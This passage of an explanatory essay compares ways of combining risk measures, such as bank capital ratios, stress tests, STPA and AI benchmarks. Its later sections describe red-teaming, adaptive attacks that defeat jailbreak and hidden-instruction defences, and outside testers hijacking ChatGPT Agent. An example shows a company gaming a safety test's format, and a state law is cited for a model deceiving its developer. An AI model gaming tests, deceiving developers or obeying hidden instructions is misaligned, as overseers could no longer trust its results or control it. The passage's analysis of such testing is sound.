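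OpenAI had complained about the generic harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The harness then in use discarded a model's private reasoning after every move, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI changed both settings, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but it uses the same settings in its own products, so the result is relevant to customers.

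ARC Prize's original reason for using a plain harness was also sound. It wanted to measure the model, not the ingenuity of the people who build software around it. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent on a familiar game with a hand-built harness, but 0 percent on an unfamiliar one. The concern about hand-built harnesses applies less to the Provider Adapter, because memory is useful in any long task and contains no hints about a particular game. More recently, Strands Agents, which makes agent software, claimed that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95 percent with the Strands harness, compared with an official 30.16 percent, though the company was reporting on its own product.

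Astra's Standard score is suitable for comparing models from different companies, and its Provider Adapter score is closer to what a customer would get. Many people made a misleading comparison between Astra's Provider Adapter score of 99.9 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol's Standard score of 7.8 percent. Astra's Standard score was 62.7 percent. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet's own launch coverage made this mistake. OpenAI's announcement cited only the 99.9 percent, as evidence that Astra had reached the benchmark's ceiling. ARC Prize now labels every result with its harness.

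Even the two headline scores differ in more than the harness, because each is the best of six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra reached 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter at high effort, where the gap is 45 points rather than 37. With the Provider Adapter, the model scored higher with no reasoning effort than it did at maximum effort on the Standard harness.

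ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has reached human-level general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most real work. The scores also don't show how consistent the model is. On the Standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no reasoning as with low reasoning. This could be a real effect or chance, and one score per setting isn't enough to tell which. Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times for this reason. At the prices ARC Prize reports, four more runs of all twelve settings would cost about $1.4 million.

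## Combining several measures: which combinations add information

A second measure adds information only where its errors differ from those of the first. Four more runs of Astra, for example, would show how much its scores vary by chance, but not whether skill at puzzle games carries over to real work, because every run would use the same games.

Suppose two tests estimate the same risk. Each has an error with standard deviation σ, and the two errors have a correlation ρ. The error of their average then has a standard deviation of

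σ × √[(1 + ρ) / 2]

If the two tests' errors are unrelated, adding the second test cuts the typical error by 29 percent, but if the errors have a correlation of 0.9, it cuts the typical error by less than 3 percent. Two jailbreak benchmarks that use the same language model as a judge probably have strongly correlated errors, since neither will count a harmful answer that the judge misses. A developer might learn more from one benchmark and user complaints than from both benchmarks, although complaints are a much cruder measure.

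Averaging suits measures of the same thing, but many useful pairs measure different things, such as a refinery's injury rate and its count of leaks. Averaging the two figures for a refinery with few injuries and many leaks would wrongly make its chance of an explosion look moderate and hide what the leak count added.

### Five numbers and one distribution

One proposal is to report more statistics. Guégan and Tarrant (2011), in *On the Necessity of Five Risk Measures*, start with 95 percent VaR, 95 percent ES (which they call tail conditional expectation) and the maximum possible loss. They show that clearly different loss distributions can have the same value for any one of these measures, or for any two.

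Different loss distributions can also share all three measures. In one of their examples, the worst 5 percent of cases run from a loss of 0 to a loss of 5 and average 2.5. Losses in that range may be equally likely, most likely near the middle, or most likely near the two ends. The table shows the results if the likelihood rises and falls in straight lines and reaches zero at its lowest points.

| Worst 5 percent of cases | 95% VaR | 95% ES | Maximum loss | Chance of a loss above 4 | 99% VaR |
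|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All losses equally likely | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 1.0% | 4.0 |
| Likeliest near the middle | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 0.4% | 3.4 |
| Likeliest near the ends | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | 1.6% | 4.4 |

A loss above 4 is four times as likely in the last row as in the row above it. The three measures are the same in both rows, but the 99 percent VaR differs. Guégan and Tarrant add it and the 99 percent ES, for a total of five measures, and recommend that regulators require banks to report several measures.

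Guégan and Tarrant draw different distributions that share all five values, and they note that infinitely many do. One can make another by moving some probability outwards from the middle of the band between two neighbouring thresholds, equally in both directions. The band keeps the same share of cases and the same average loss, so none of the reported figures changes. This works however many thresholds the bank reports, so there is nothing special about five, despite the paper's title.

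Extra measures narrow the possibilities. If a bank knows only that its 95 percent VaR is 0, its ES is 2.5 and its maximum loss is 5, the chance of a loss above 4 could be anywhere from almost zero to about 3.1 percent. If it also knows that its 99 percent VaR is 4, that chance is about 1 percent. A bank that would fail after a loss of 4 should therefore add a measure that determines the chance of exceeding that loss, and needs no others for this purpose.

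The maximum loss is the least useful of the five. A trader who has sold shares she doesn't own, for example, has no largest possible loss. A more serious problem is that a bank would normally calculate all five figures from one model of its losses. If that model rules out a nationwide fall in house prices, as UBS's hedges in effect did, all five will be too low.

### Two ratios for one bank

The best-studied pair of risk measures differs in a more useful way. Both divide a bank's capital by its assets, but one adjusts the assets for risk and the other does not:

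leverage ratio = capital / total assets

risk-weighted ratio = capital / sum of (weight × asset)

The first international rules, from 1988, gave the debts of rich countries' governments a weight of 0, home mortgages 50 percent and company loans 100 percent. Later rules let large banks estimate the weights with their own models. Before the financial crisis, regulators in most countries relied on the risk-weighted ratio alone.

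A bank's risk-weighted ratio can look healthy when it has little capital relative to its total assets, and its leverage ratio doesn't account for how risky those assets are. For example, a bank with assets of 1,000 and capital of 25 might hold 700 in government bonds, 200 in mortgages and 100 in company loans, giving it risk-weighted assets of 200. Its risk-weighted ratio is a comfortable 12.5 percent, but its leverage ratio is only 2.5 percent, so a 2.5 percent fall in the value of its assets would wipe out its capital. A second bank has capital of 60 and has lent all 1,000 to companies. Its leverage ratio of 6 percent looks much better, even though its loans are far riskier than government bonds.

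In *The dog and the frisbee*, Haldane and Madouros (2012) compared risk-weighted capital ratios and leverage ratios as predictors of bank failure. They studied about 100 banks worldwide that each had more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006, and counted the 37 that went into resolution or needed government intervention as failed. The failed banks' risk-weighted ratios before the crisis were not significantly different from the survivors', but their leverage ratios were 1.2 percentage points lower on average, a statistically significant difference.

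They then looked at about 8,500 mostly small American banks, of which 442 had gone into receivership since 2007, and found the reverse. The risk-weighted ratio predicted failure, but the leverage ratio did not do so reliably. In *Predicting bank failures*, Yang found a milder version of this pattern in 417 failures between 2008 and 2012. The leverage ratio was the better predictor for large banks, while both ratios mattered for smaller ones.

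Haldane and Madouros offer two explanations for the reversal. Small banks' risks may be simple enough for risk weights to capture. Alternatively, American banks already had to meet a minimum leverage ratio, which may have pushed them towards riskier assets. The leverage ratio doesn't measure how risky a bank's assets are, so it would miss this shift.

Later work at the Bank of England supports the second explanation, though not conclusively. In *The more the merrier?*, Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues (2021) studied 76 large banks using figures from 2006. Across the whole sample, the leverage ratio was the best single predictor and the risk-weighted ratio the worst. In North America, where regulators had limited leverage before the crisis, the risk-weighted ratio did better than the leverage ratio. In both cases, the better predictor was the ratio that banks had been under less pressure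 to manage. Buckmann and colleagues acknowledge that other differences between the regions could also explain this.

They also tested a rule that flags a bank if its leverage ratio, risk-weighted ratio or net stable funding ratio falls below a minimum. The net stable funding ratio compares a bank's deposits and other long-lasting funding with the funding its assets require over a year. To catch 85 percent of the failures with one measure, a regulator would have needed a minimum of 5 percent for the leverage ratio, about 9 percent for the risk-weighted ratio, or 109 percent for the funding ratio. With all three together, the minimums could have been 4.15, 5.52 and 76 percent, and the rule would have flagged fewer healthy banks.

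Part of this advantage is automatic. The researchers chose the minimums that worked best for these banks, and a rule with three minimums becomes a rule with one when the other two are set to zero, so it can't do worse on the data used to choose them. The results broadly held with figures from 2005, but that is a weak check because it concerns the same crisis. The paper also includes fairer tests, on data not used to fit the rules, and concludes that the evidence "generally" supports a small set of measures. If the regulator was content to catch fewer than 80 percent of failures, the leverage ratio alone did as well as all three measures, and the other two helped only by catching failures it missed.

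The two Bank of England studies are also not independent. Haldane and Madouros drew on early results from research by Sujit Kapadia, one of Buckmann's co-authors, and both studies cover the same few dozen failures.

Regulators now require both ratios. *Basel III*, the international rules agreed after the crisis, added a minimum leverage ratio because, as *Bank Leverage Ratios, Risk and Competition* recounts, banks with little capital relative to total assets had often got into severe difficulty despite high risk-weighted ratios. Each requirement also limits the obvious way around the other. A bank can meet a leverage minimum while swapping safe assets for risky ones, or meet a risk-weighted minimum while accumulating assets whose weights are too low. Haldane and Madouros therefore wanted the two ratios to have equal standing, but Basel III made leverage the backstop.

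The new leverage minimum does lead banks to take more risk, as feared, but the effect seems to be small. Grill and Lang found, in a model and in data on EU banks, that banks constrained by such a minimum take slightly more risk and that the extra capital more than offsets it. The leverage ratio may still become a worse predictor than it was in 2006, when large banks outside North America generally had no minimum to meet.

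### When more indicators make a forecast worse

Buckmann's rule had three numbers to fit, but methods that estimate a weight for each of many measures need far more data. Haldane and Madouros tested five standard indicators of a bank's health (capital, asset quality, management, earnings and liquidity) on their American sample. They estimated the weights from a random group of banks, used them to predict failures among 4,279 others, and repeated this 10,000 times.

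With groups of 100 banks, the five indicators combined predicted failure worse than any one of them alone, and worse than giving every bank the same probability of failure. A group of 100 contains only about five failures, but the model has to estimate six numbers, one for each indicator and one for the overall failure rate, so it fits chance features of those five banks. With groups of 1,000, the combination predicted better than the constant probability but still worse than liquidity alone.

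Giglio, Kelly and Pruitt (2015), in *Systemic Risk and the Macroeconomy*, ran a larger test of the same kind on 19 measures of systemic risk, including CoVaR and a forerunner of SRISK. They asked how well each measure, and several combinations, forecast bad quarters for industrial production. For each forecast date they predicted the 20th percentile of the next quarter's surprise, meaning the part of the change in production that its own history could not predict. They scored the forecasts with the pinball loss:

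score = 1 − (average loss of the forecast) / (average loss using the historical percentile)

A score of zero means the forecast did as well as the historical percentile, and a negative score means it did worse.

They combined the measures in several ways, including a regression with a separate weight for every measure and a plain average. A third method, which they call partial quantile regression, first estimates how strongly each measure, taken alone, has been associated with bad quarters. It then uses those strengths as weights to combine the measures into a single index, and fits the forecast to that index. The table gives results for the United States. The test starts in a different year in each column, and each forecast uses only earlier data.

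| Forecast based on | From 1950 | From 1976 | From 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All available measures in one regression | −58.2% | −36.9% | 7.1% |
| Plain average | −2.3% | −3.8% | −11.4% |
| Weighted index | 6.4% | 13.0% | 15.0% |
| CatFin, the best single measure in most tests | 5.7% | 13.3% | 17.8% |

The full regression fitted past data best but forecast very poorly in two of the three periods. The weighted index improved on the historical benchmark by 6 to 15 percent. It mostly failed to predict the median quarter, so it detected a greater danger of a bad outcome rather than a general slowdown. Its gains were only 1 percent in Britain and 5 percent in the euro area. The paper's text describes these gains as significant, but its table does not mark them as such.

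CatFin, a single measure, beat the index in four of the five comparisons across the three regions. It estimates VaR for the financial sector from how widely returns differ between firms in the same month. So a measure based on VaR did about as well as an index of nineteen measures. But nobody could have chosen CatFin in 1976, because its inventors published it in 2012. Of the 18 measures with enough data to test from 1976, seven forecast worse than the historical percentile. When Giglio and colleagues switched from industrial production to a broader index of economic activity, CatFin scored 2.5 percent, the weighted index 3.7 percent and a measure of market turbulence 7.7 percent. The weighted index was seldom the best forecaster, but a regulator who used it did not have to guess which measure would be.

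Haldane and Madouros argue for equal weights. They cite avalanche forecasters, who can identify over 90 percent of past accidents by counting how many of a few warning signs are present, and investors, who often do better by splitting their money evenly than by calculating an ideal portfolio. Equal weights avoid the estimation errors that ruined the full regression, but they probably work for avalanches because experienced people had already chosen signs that matter. The plain average that failed for Giglio and colleagues included every measure they had, even those that were mostly noise.

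The nineteen measures also overlap. CoVaR and ΔCoVaR have a correlation of 0.95, and ΔCoVaR has a correlation of 0.93 with a measure of how far banks' shares fall on the market's worst days. An analyst who averages three measures, two of them near-duplicates, unintentionally gives two-thirds of the weight to what those two measure.

### Averages, floors, the worst result and profiles

Someone with several measures still has to turn them into a decision. The table compares two ways of doing this, averaging the ratios and setting a separate floor for each. It covers the two banks described above and a third with more varied assets, each with total assets of 1,000. The floors, which Buckmann and colleagues use as examples, are 3 percent for the leverage ratio and 8.5 percent for the risk-weighted ratio. For the average, each ratio is expressed as a percentage of its floor.

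| Bank | Leverage ratio | Risk-weighted ratio | Average, as % of floor | Passes on the average? | Passes both floors? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly government bonds | 2.5% | 12.5% | 115% | Yes | No |
| Only company loans | 6.0% | 6.0% | 135% | Yes | No |
| Varied assets | 4.5% | 9.0% | 128% | Yes | Yes |

All three banks pass on the average. The bank that has lent only to companies ranks first, despite having far less capital than its risks require. Only the bank with varied assets passes both floors.

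An average is still the right choice when the measures are noisy readings of one quantity, as Giglio and colleagues assumed, or when a good result on one measure makes up for a bad one on another. Unlike floors, it also ranks everything. Its weakness is that people will raise whichever measure is easiest to raise. Suppose an AI company's model scores 60 on each of two safety tests and needs 70. A week spent learning the first test's format adds 3 points to that score without making the model any safer, while a week of repairs adds 1 point on the second test. If the customer requires an average of 70, the company can spend seven weeks on the format and none on repairs. If the customer requires 70 on each test, the company has to spend ten weeks on repairs. The floor works here because the second test is hard to game. If both tests were easy to game, requiring 70 on each would only lead the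 company to game both.

One drawback of floors is that they can be redundant, which is easy to check for the two bank ratios. A bank reaches the leverage floor first if its average risk weight is below 3 / 8.5, or about 35 percent, and the risk-weighted floor first if it is above. The leverage floor therefore never constrains a bank that lends only to companies, though the bank still has to calculate and report the ratio. Casellina, Castren and colleagues (2026) point out that the two main liquidity requirements have the same form as the capital ones, since each compares weighted sums from the same balance sheet. A new requirement matters only if its weights rule out some balance sheet that the existing requirements allow.

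There is disagreement about whether the present rules pass that test. The Veblen Institute argues that the two liquidity ratios overlap so much that regulators could merge them. It would also replace the risk-weighted ratio with a strict leverage ratio, because banks can manipulate the models behind the weights. The complaint about the models is fair, but the American results are a warning against relying on a leverage ratio alone.

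Judging a system by its worst result combines a floor with a ranking. If each ratio is expressed as a percentage of its floor, the lowest is 106 for the varied bank, 83 for the bond bank and 71 for the company lender, which is a more sensible order than the average gives. The method needs a common scale, which the floors provide for the banks. It also becomes harsher with every measure added, which gives an organisation judged this way a good reason to measure less. If ten measures all have a true value of 100 and independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 5, the lowest of the ten will be about 92 on average.

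The remaining option is to publish a profile, as the Princeton group does for AI agents, and let users decide what to do with it. A profile keeps the information that the other methods discard, and different users can weigh it differently. But a manager who wants to go ahead can find a reason to discount a bad figure. JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office breached the limits on all five of its measures and carried on. It helps if people write down, before the results arrive, what they will do if a given measure is bad. Aikman et al. suggest something similar for banks, using short decision trees with one question at each step, so that anyone can see afterwards which answer led to the decision. A supervisor might first check whether the leverage ratio is below 4 percent and investigate if it is. If not, she would ask about the bank's funding.

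### Twenty checks at 5 percent

Every added floor is another chance of a false alarm. If each of 20 independent checks wrongly flags a sound system 5 percent of the time, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

Independent measures add information, but they also produce more false alarms. A developer who runs 20 independent tests on a sound model, each with a 5 percent false alarm rate, will see at least one failure about two times in three, and people who see that many false alarms learn to ignore them. Twenty copies of the same test would raise a false alarm only 5 percent of the time, but nineteen of them would add no information.

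The standard correction is to divide each check's 5 percent false-alarm rate by 20. Each check then flags a sound system 0.25 percent of the time, and the chance of any false alarm falls to about 5 percent. But the stricter checks also miss more real faults. If a fault shifts a check's result by three standard deviations and the errors follow a bell curve, the original check detects it 91 percent of the time and the stricter one 58 percent.

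Another approach is to act only when at least two of the 20 checks fail. This reduces the chance of a false alarm to 26 percent, but it misses any fault that only one measure can detect, and such faults are the reason for having different measures. Where a test is easy to repeat, keeping the 5 percent level and rerunning any failed check on fresh data works better. A sound system then has about a 5 percent chance of failing at least one of the 20 checks twice, as with the strict version, while the checks catch a real fault of the size above 83 percent of the time. An AI developer can usually rerun a check with new prompts, but a bank supervisor can't collect a second set of data for 2006.

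How much false alarms matter depends on what follows them. Buckmann and colleagues argue that needlessly examining a healthy bank does far less harm than letting a large one fail, which is a reason to accept many false alarms. Fewer would be acceptable if every alarm closed a bank. A correct alarm can also look false if the response to it succeeds. Giglio and colleagues found that high systemic risk tends to precede large cuts in the Federal Reserve's interest rate. If a measure prompts such a cut and the cut prevents a recession, the measure will appear to have been wrong.

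### Choosing the set

In *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (2018), Manheim, who co-wrote the classification of Goodhart's law described earlier, recommends designing a set of metrics by starting from the goal and asking how people could exploit the gap between it and each proposed metric. Diverse metrics are harder to exploit because people have to exploit several gaps at once. He also discusses keeping a metric secret, choosing at random which metrics will count, and specifying them only after the work is done.

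These methods work because they make it less worthwhile to prepare for just one test. If an auditor has ten safety tests and draws two at random each year, a company that has prepared for only one of them benefits, on average, in one year out of five. The drawback is that honest companies know less about what they have to achieve. Secrecy also makes the auditor's mistakes harder to find, whereas Princeton's readers were able to spot the error in a formula that had been published. Publishing the full list of tests and drawing from it at random avoids most of this problem.

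*Reliance on Metrics Is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2022) also recommends a slate of metrics, because AI systems often optimise proxies, such as how long people watch a video instead of how satisfied they are. Alongside these metrics, it recommends outside audits, qualitative accounts and involving the people a system affects most. A user's account of feeling unable to stop watching is subject to different errors from a count of minutes, so it adds more to that count than a second measure of viewing would. Such accounts take longer to collect and are hard to compare across systems.

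Analysts can test a proposed measure by checking which past failures and near-misses it would have flagged that the existing measures did not. At Texas City, a count of days away from work would have added almost no information to the injury rate, but a record of high liquid levels in the tower would have shown a danger that the injury rate did not.

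## Stress tests, scenarios and outside inquiry

Analysts can check a measure against past failures, but not against conditions that have never occurred. In some methods, they therefore start from an imagined disaster, or from how the system works, and choose a measure later.

### A bank in a recession

A stress test estimates what a chosen adverse scenario would do to a system, without relying on the scenario's probability. Borio, Drehmann and Tsatsaronis (2012), in *Stress-testing macro stress testing*, divide a stress test into a set of exposures, a scenario, a model that turns the scenario into losses, and a measure of the outcome. For banks, that measure is usually the capital left at the end of the scenario.

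Suppose a bank has 400 in company loans, 250 in mortgages, 50 in credit-card debt and 300 in government bonds. Its capital is 90, and its supervisor requires at least 40. The scenario is a deep recession in which interest rates fall by one percentage point. Judging by earlier recessions, the bank would lose 8 percent of its company loans, 4 percent of its mortgages and 20 percent of its credit-card debt, or 52 in total. It would earn 20 before those losses. The bonds pay fixed interest, so they gain value when rates fall. With a duration of 5, they gain 5 percent, or 15. The remaining capital is

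90 − 52 + 20 + 15 = 73

and the bank passes.

American supervisors stress-test the largest banks every year. The Federal Reserve (2026) reported in June that 32 banks would lose nearly $708 billion in a recession with 10 percent unemployment, a 30 percent fall in house prices and a 58 percent fall in share prices. Their combined capital ratio would drop from 12.8 percent to a low of 11.2 percent, still above the required minimum of 4.5 percent.

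### Working back from failure

A reverse stress test starts with the failure and looks for events that could cause it. The bank in the example reaches its minimum if its capital falls by 50. The table compares the original scenario with three ways this could happen.

| Scenario | Loan losses | Income before losses | Change in value of bonds | Capital left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original recession | 52 | 20 | +15 | 73 |
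| Much deeper recession | 85 | 20 | +15 | 40 |
| Rates rise 3.3 points and depositors leave | 0 | 0 | −50 | 40 |
| Rates rise 2 points in a milder recession | 40 | 20 | −30 | 40 |

In the last row, the bank loses less on its loans than in the original scenario but still ends up at the minimum. The bonds raised the bank's capital in the original test, so anyone who looked only at that result might have thought the bonds made it safer.

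A bank that holds a government bond until it matures gets its money back. If depositors withdraw their money before then, the bank has to sell its bonds at the lower price.

The analysts then decide which of these events to worry about. Five-year Treasury yields rose by about three points in the fourteen months after the end of 2021, when a rise of 3.3 points might have seemed far-fetched. Borio and his co-authors note that people often judge a scenario's plausibility by what has happened before, so they may dismiss a danger that a reverse test reveals.

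### Mild results before 2008

On 19 August 2008, the International Monetary Fund wrote of Iceland's banks that "stress tests suggest that the system is resilient". Within eight weeks, the country's three largest banks had collapsed. Borio and colleagues know of no stress test of a whole banking system that identified the growing dangers before the crisis.

One reason was that the tests usually started with a severe recession and calculated what it would do to banks. But in a sample of 43 banking crises in 30 countries, output generally fell sharply only after the crisis had begun. The banks were fragile enough for an ordinary shock to bring them down. The models largely left out the forced selling and loss of funding that made such a shock damaging, so analysts could produce serious losses only by assuming an enormous shock.

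Banks also look healthiest going into a stress test at the end of a boom, when profits are high and few borrowers default. Alfaro and Drehmann (2009), in *Macro stress tests and crises*, found that most scenarios based on historical data were too mild unless the economy was already weak.

More severe stress tests would not always have helped. Borio and colleagues reconstructed a common kind of test for asset-backed securities, which include mortgage securities. Starting in February 2007, they assumed that these securities would default at the highest rates ever recorded for company bonds with the same credit rating, roughly those of the Great Depression. They cut the prices of the securities that did not default by three times the worst annual fall since 1990. Actual prices still fell further in every rating class except the highest. The scenario was extreme, but it treated mortgage securities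 like company bonds. Past data also reassured UBS when it left its mortgage holdings only partly hedged.

A better scenario might not have persuaded anyone either, because its figures would have seemed implausible in 2006. A common measure of strain in lending between banks fluctuated between 0.10 and 0.15 percentage points before the crisis, then rose above 3 during it.

### Nineteen banks in 2009

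The best-known success of stress testing came in early 2009, during the financial crisis, when American authorities tested the 19 largest banks against a recession worse than forecasters expected and published each bank's result. They told ten of the banks to raise a total of $75 billion. Nine raised their share from private investors within six months, according to Barr (2025), in *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing*. Bank shares recovered, and the cost of insuring against the largest banks' default fell back to its level before the worst of the crisis.

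Barr worked at the Treasury at the time, so he is describing his own side's achievement. He also credits the government's promise to supply capital to any bank that couldn't raise it. Without that promise, the news that ten large banks were short of capital might have started a run on them. So we can't tell how much of the recovery came from the test.

Borio and colleagues give a plausible reason why stress tests work better once a crisis has begun. By 2009 it was clear that the danger lay in housing, so supervisors could easily choose a scenario, and bankers could not credibly dismiss a pessimistic one. In a calm year, supervisors have a harder time both choosing a scenario and getting bankers to take it seriously.

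### Rates that only fell

The Federal Reserve's policy required its severe scenario to include unemployment of at least 10 percent. In *Multiple Scenarios in Stress Testing*, Barr (2023), by then the Fed's head of bank supervision, acknowledged that such conditions usually come with low inflation and falling interest rates. Three large American banks failed that spring, when inflation was high and interest rates were rising.

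CU Times (2023) reported that the tests had almost always assumed rates would fall to zero, except in 2013 and 2015. The Federal Reserve's *Dodd-Frank Act Stress Test Publications* show that even the 2022 baseline scenario, which assumed a growing economy, put the three-month rate at only about 1.5 percent after three years. The actual rate passed 4.5 percent within about a year.

A better scenario would not have revealed the weakness of Silicon Valley Bank, the first of the large failures, because the bank had grown so quickly that it had never taken the Federal Reserve's test, according to Fortune (2023). Its own risk measures had shown the danger until the bank changed an assumption. A test with rising rates could still have shown how exposed other banks were, and might have led supervisors to check smaller ones for the same exposure.

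The Federal Reserve tried an additional market shock with higher inflation, and banks generally did better in it than in the usual one. But Barr pointed out that it left out unrealised losses from higher interest rates, such as those on bonds a bank has not yet sold. A supervisor can therefore choose a scenario that covers the relevant risk and still leave out the loss that matters.

A set of scenarios therefore misses any danger that none of them triggers. Testing banks against ten recessions of different depths would not have identified one that fails when interest rates rise. Barr thought a fairly small number of scenarios could be enough if they differed in kind. Feldberg (2024) told Congress that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank run exploratory scenarios every other year. The European Central Bank's 2024 scenario was a cyberattack.

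### The American test after 2025

In American stress tests, the more capital a bank loses in the scenario, the more it must hold. In December 2024, banking associations sued the Federal Reserve, arguing that it should publish its models and scenarios for comment before using them. It proposed changes in April and October 2025. In February 2026 it froze the capital requirements based on the tests until 2027 so that it could first consider responses to the proposals. Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, objected that the requirements would be out of date. The 2026 test still went ahead, with a scenario in which ten-year rates fall by 1.8 percentage points.

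*Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the Board adopted the changes on 30 September by six votes to one. TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade de teste* gives the details. Each year the Federal Reserve will ask for comments on its scenarios and on important changes to its models. Banks with large trading operations will face two market shocks instead of one, and the shock that causes the larger loss will count. From 2028, a bank's capital requirement will depend on the average of its last two results. The Federal Reserve expects this to halve the yearly swings in requirements without changing the total much.

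The additional market shock is an improvement because, when the two shocks move a price in opposite directions, a bank that would profit from a fall in that price is also tested against a rise. With averaging, if the scenario takes 2 points off a bank's capital ratio one year and 4 points the next, the bank will need capital for a loss of 3 points. That is sensible if the change was mostly noise in the models, but if the bank has become riskier, its requirement will be too low for a year.

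Barr cast the dissenting vote. His main worry about publishing the models is that banks will use them to prepare for the test. He gives an example from the late 2010s, when some banks bought short-term contracts that would pay out in a deep recession like the one in the scenario. The contracts were cheap because investors thought such a recession very unlikely, and buying them reduced some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars. In a real downturn, the contracts would have been too expensive to renew.

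Publication also lets outsiders find mistakes, which is a strong argument for it when the result determines how much capital a bank must hold. But banks are the outsiders with the most to gain, and they have little reason to point out errors that make their requirements too low. Barr would prefer to separate the test from the capital requirement and raise the fixed requirements to compensate. Banks would then have less reason to game the test, and supervisors could choose more varied scenarios. He concedes that the requirements would fit each bank's risks less closely.

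### When no part fails

A stress test starts with a shock, but some accidents happen without one. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) for systems that can be unsafe even when every part works as specified. Multiplying the parts' failure rates misses such accidents because no part fails.

An analyst first lists the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. She then draws a diagram of who or what controls each process, which commands they give, and what information they receive in return. For every command, she asks when it would be dangerous to give it, withhold it, mistime it, or stop it too early or too late. Finally, she looks for reasons a controller might do that.

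NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in December 1999, shows how this works. The hazard was hitting the ground too fast. The lander's software controlled the descent engines and had to shut them down at touchdown, which it detected through sensors in the legs.

| Command | How it could be unsafe |
|---|---|
| Shutdown withheld | The engines keep firing on the ground and tip the lander over |
| Shutdown given at the wrong time | The engines stop while the lander is still falling |
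| Braking thrust stopped too soon | The lander has not slowed down enough |

The analyst now asks why the software might shut down the engines in mid-air. It would do so if the sensors signalled a touchdown, so she looks for anything other than landing that could trigger them. The legs unfold high above the surface, and the jolt can trigger the sensors briefly. If the software stores that signal and reads it later, it will stop the engines too early. NASA's investigators considered this the most probable cause of the loss, with the engines shutting down about 40 metres above the ground. The remedy is to discard any signal recorded before the final descent.

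Finding the right path is easier when the answer is already known. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2019) made a fairer comparison in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*. They applied STPA and FMEA, the car makers' method of listing possible faults one at a time, to a collision-avoidance system for cars. Both methods found hazards of every type in the study. STPA found more software errors and a slightly larger number of dangerous interactions, while FMEA found more component failures. This is a case study of a single system, so it supports using the two methods together more than replacing one with the other.

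STPA also gives no probabilities. An engineer who finds 200 unsafe commands may still need rough failure rates to decide which to fix first.

### Attacks without a script

Red-teaming an AI model is like running a reverse stress test on a bank. Testers choose a harmful result, such as getting an agent to reveal a password, and try whatever might produce it. When an attack partly works, they change it and try again, which a benchmark with fixed prompts doesn't allow.

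Suppose a model resists all 500 attacks in a benchmark, and a red-teamer then finds another attack that always works. Adding it to the benchmark raises the failure rate only from 0 to 0.2 percent. But an attacker who knows about the new attack will use only that one and succeed every time.

Good evidence shows that open-ended attacks find weaknesses that fixed ones miss. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined twelve defences against jailbreaks and against instructions hidden in the material a model reads. Most of the defences' developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the twelve.

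When a red team gets a model to produce a harmful answer, it shows that a determined attacker can get through, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary users will see such an answer. A failure to find problems is also hard to interpret, because the team may have lacked time or skill. Developers usually choose the testers, decide which harms they look for, and set how long they have. Readers of a red-team report need to know those limits as well as the findings.

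### Incidents and near-misses

Incident reporting doesn't require anyone to imagine the failure in advance. Airlines have benefited from it for decades. NASA has collected confidential reports of near-misses from pilots and air traffic controllers since 1976, and American regulators waive some penalties for those who promptly report an unintentional violation.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the clearest AI example, because investigators used records of the incident, not a benchmark, to learn how the agents had worked together.

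Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most advanced AI models to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Three of the law's four categories of incident apply only after harm has occurred. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The reporting requirement therefore does not cover most near-misses, although they are much more common than disasters and can provide some of the same lessons.

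The number of incident reports is a poor basis for comparing developers, as a count of near-misses is for refineries, because it depends partly on how many users a developer has and how carefully it looks for problems. Who files the reports and what counts as an incident largely determine what everyone else learns.

### Evaluators from outside

Outside evaluators can find problems that a developer has missed or has reason to play down. In 2025, OpenAI reported that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI's engineers at first thought were unusable. The centre's testers combined the flaws with a method for hijacking the agent, and the attack succeeded about half the time. An attacker could have taken over the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one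 business day.

The danger came from a combination of flaws, as in Leveson's analysis, and testing each flaw alone would have missed it. OpenAI chose to publish this case, which ended well for the company, so the case doesn't show how often outside testers find serious problems or how often developers fix them so quickly.

An outside evaluator may be only partly independent, because the developer can limit what the evaluator examines or publishes, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did with METR. An evaluator who can choose the tests, see the model's full records and publish without the developer's approval can find more, but that access may expose trade secrets or users' data. A regulator could see the sensitive material and publish only the conclusions, but outsiders would have to trust the regulator.

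### Arguing that a system is safe

A safety case is a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain began requiring operators of offshore oil platforms to write safety cases after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. A safety case can include a benchmark score, but the developer has to explain what the score is evidence for.

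Suppose a developer claims that its payment agent will send money to the wrong account in no more than one session in 100,000. It argues that the agent attempts a wrong payment once in 1,000 sessions and that a human reviewer misses one wrong payment in 100. Multiplying the two rates gives the claimed figure.

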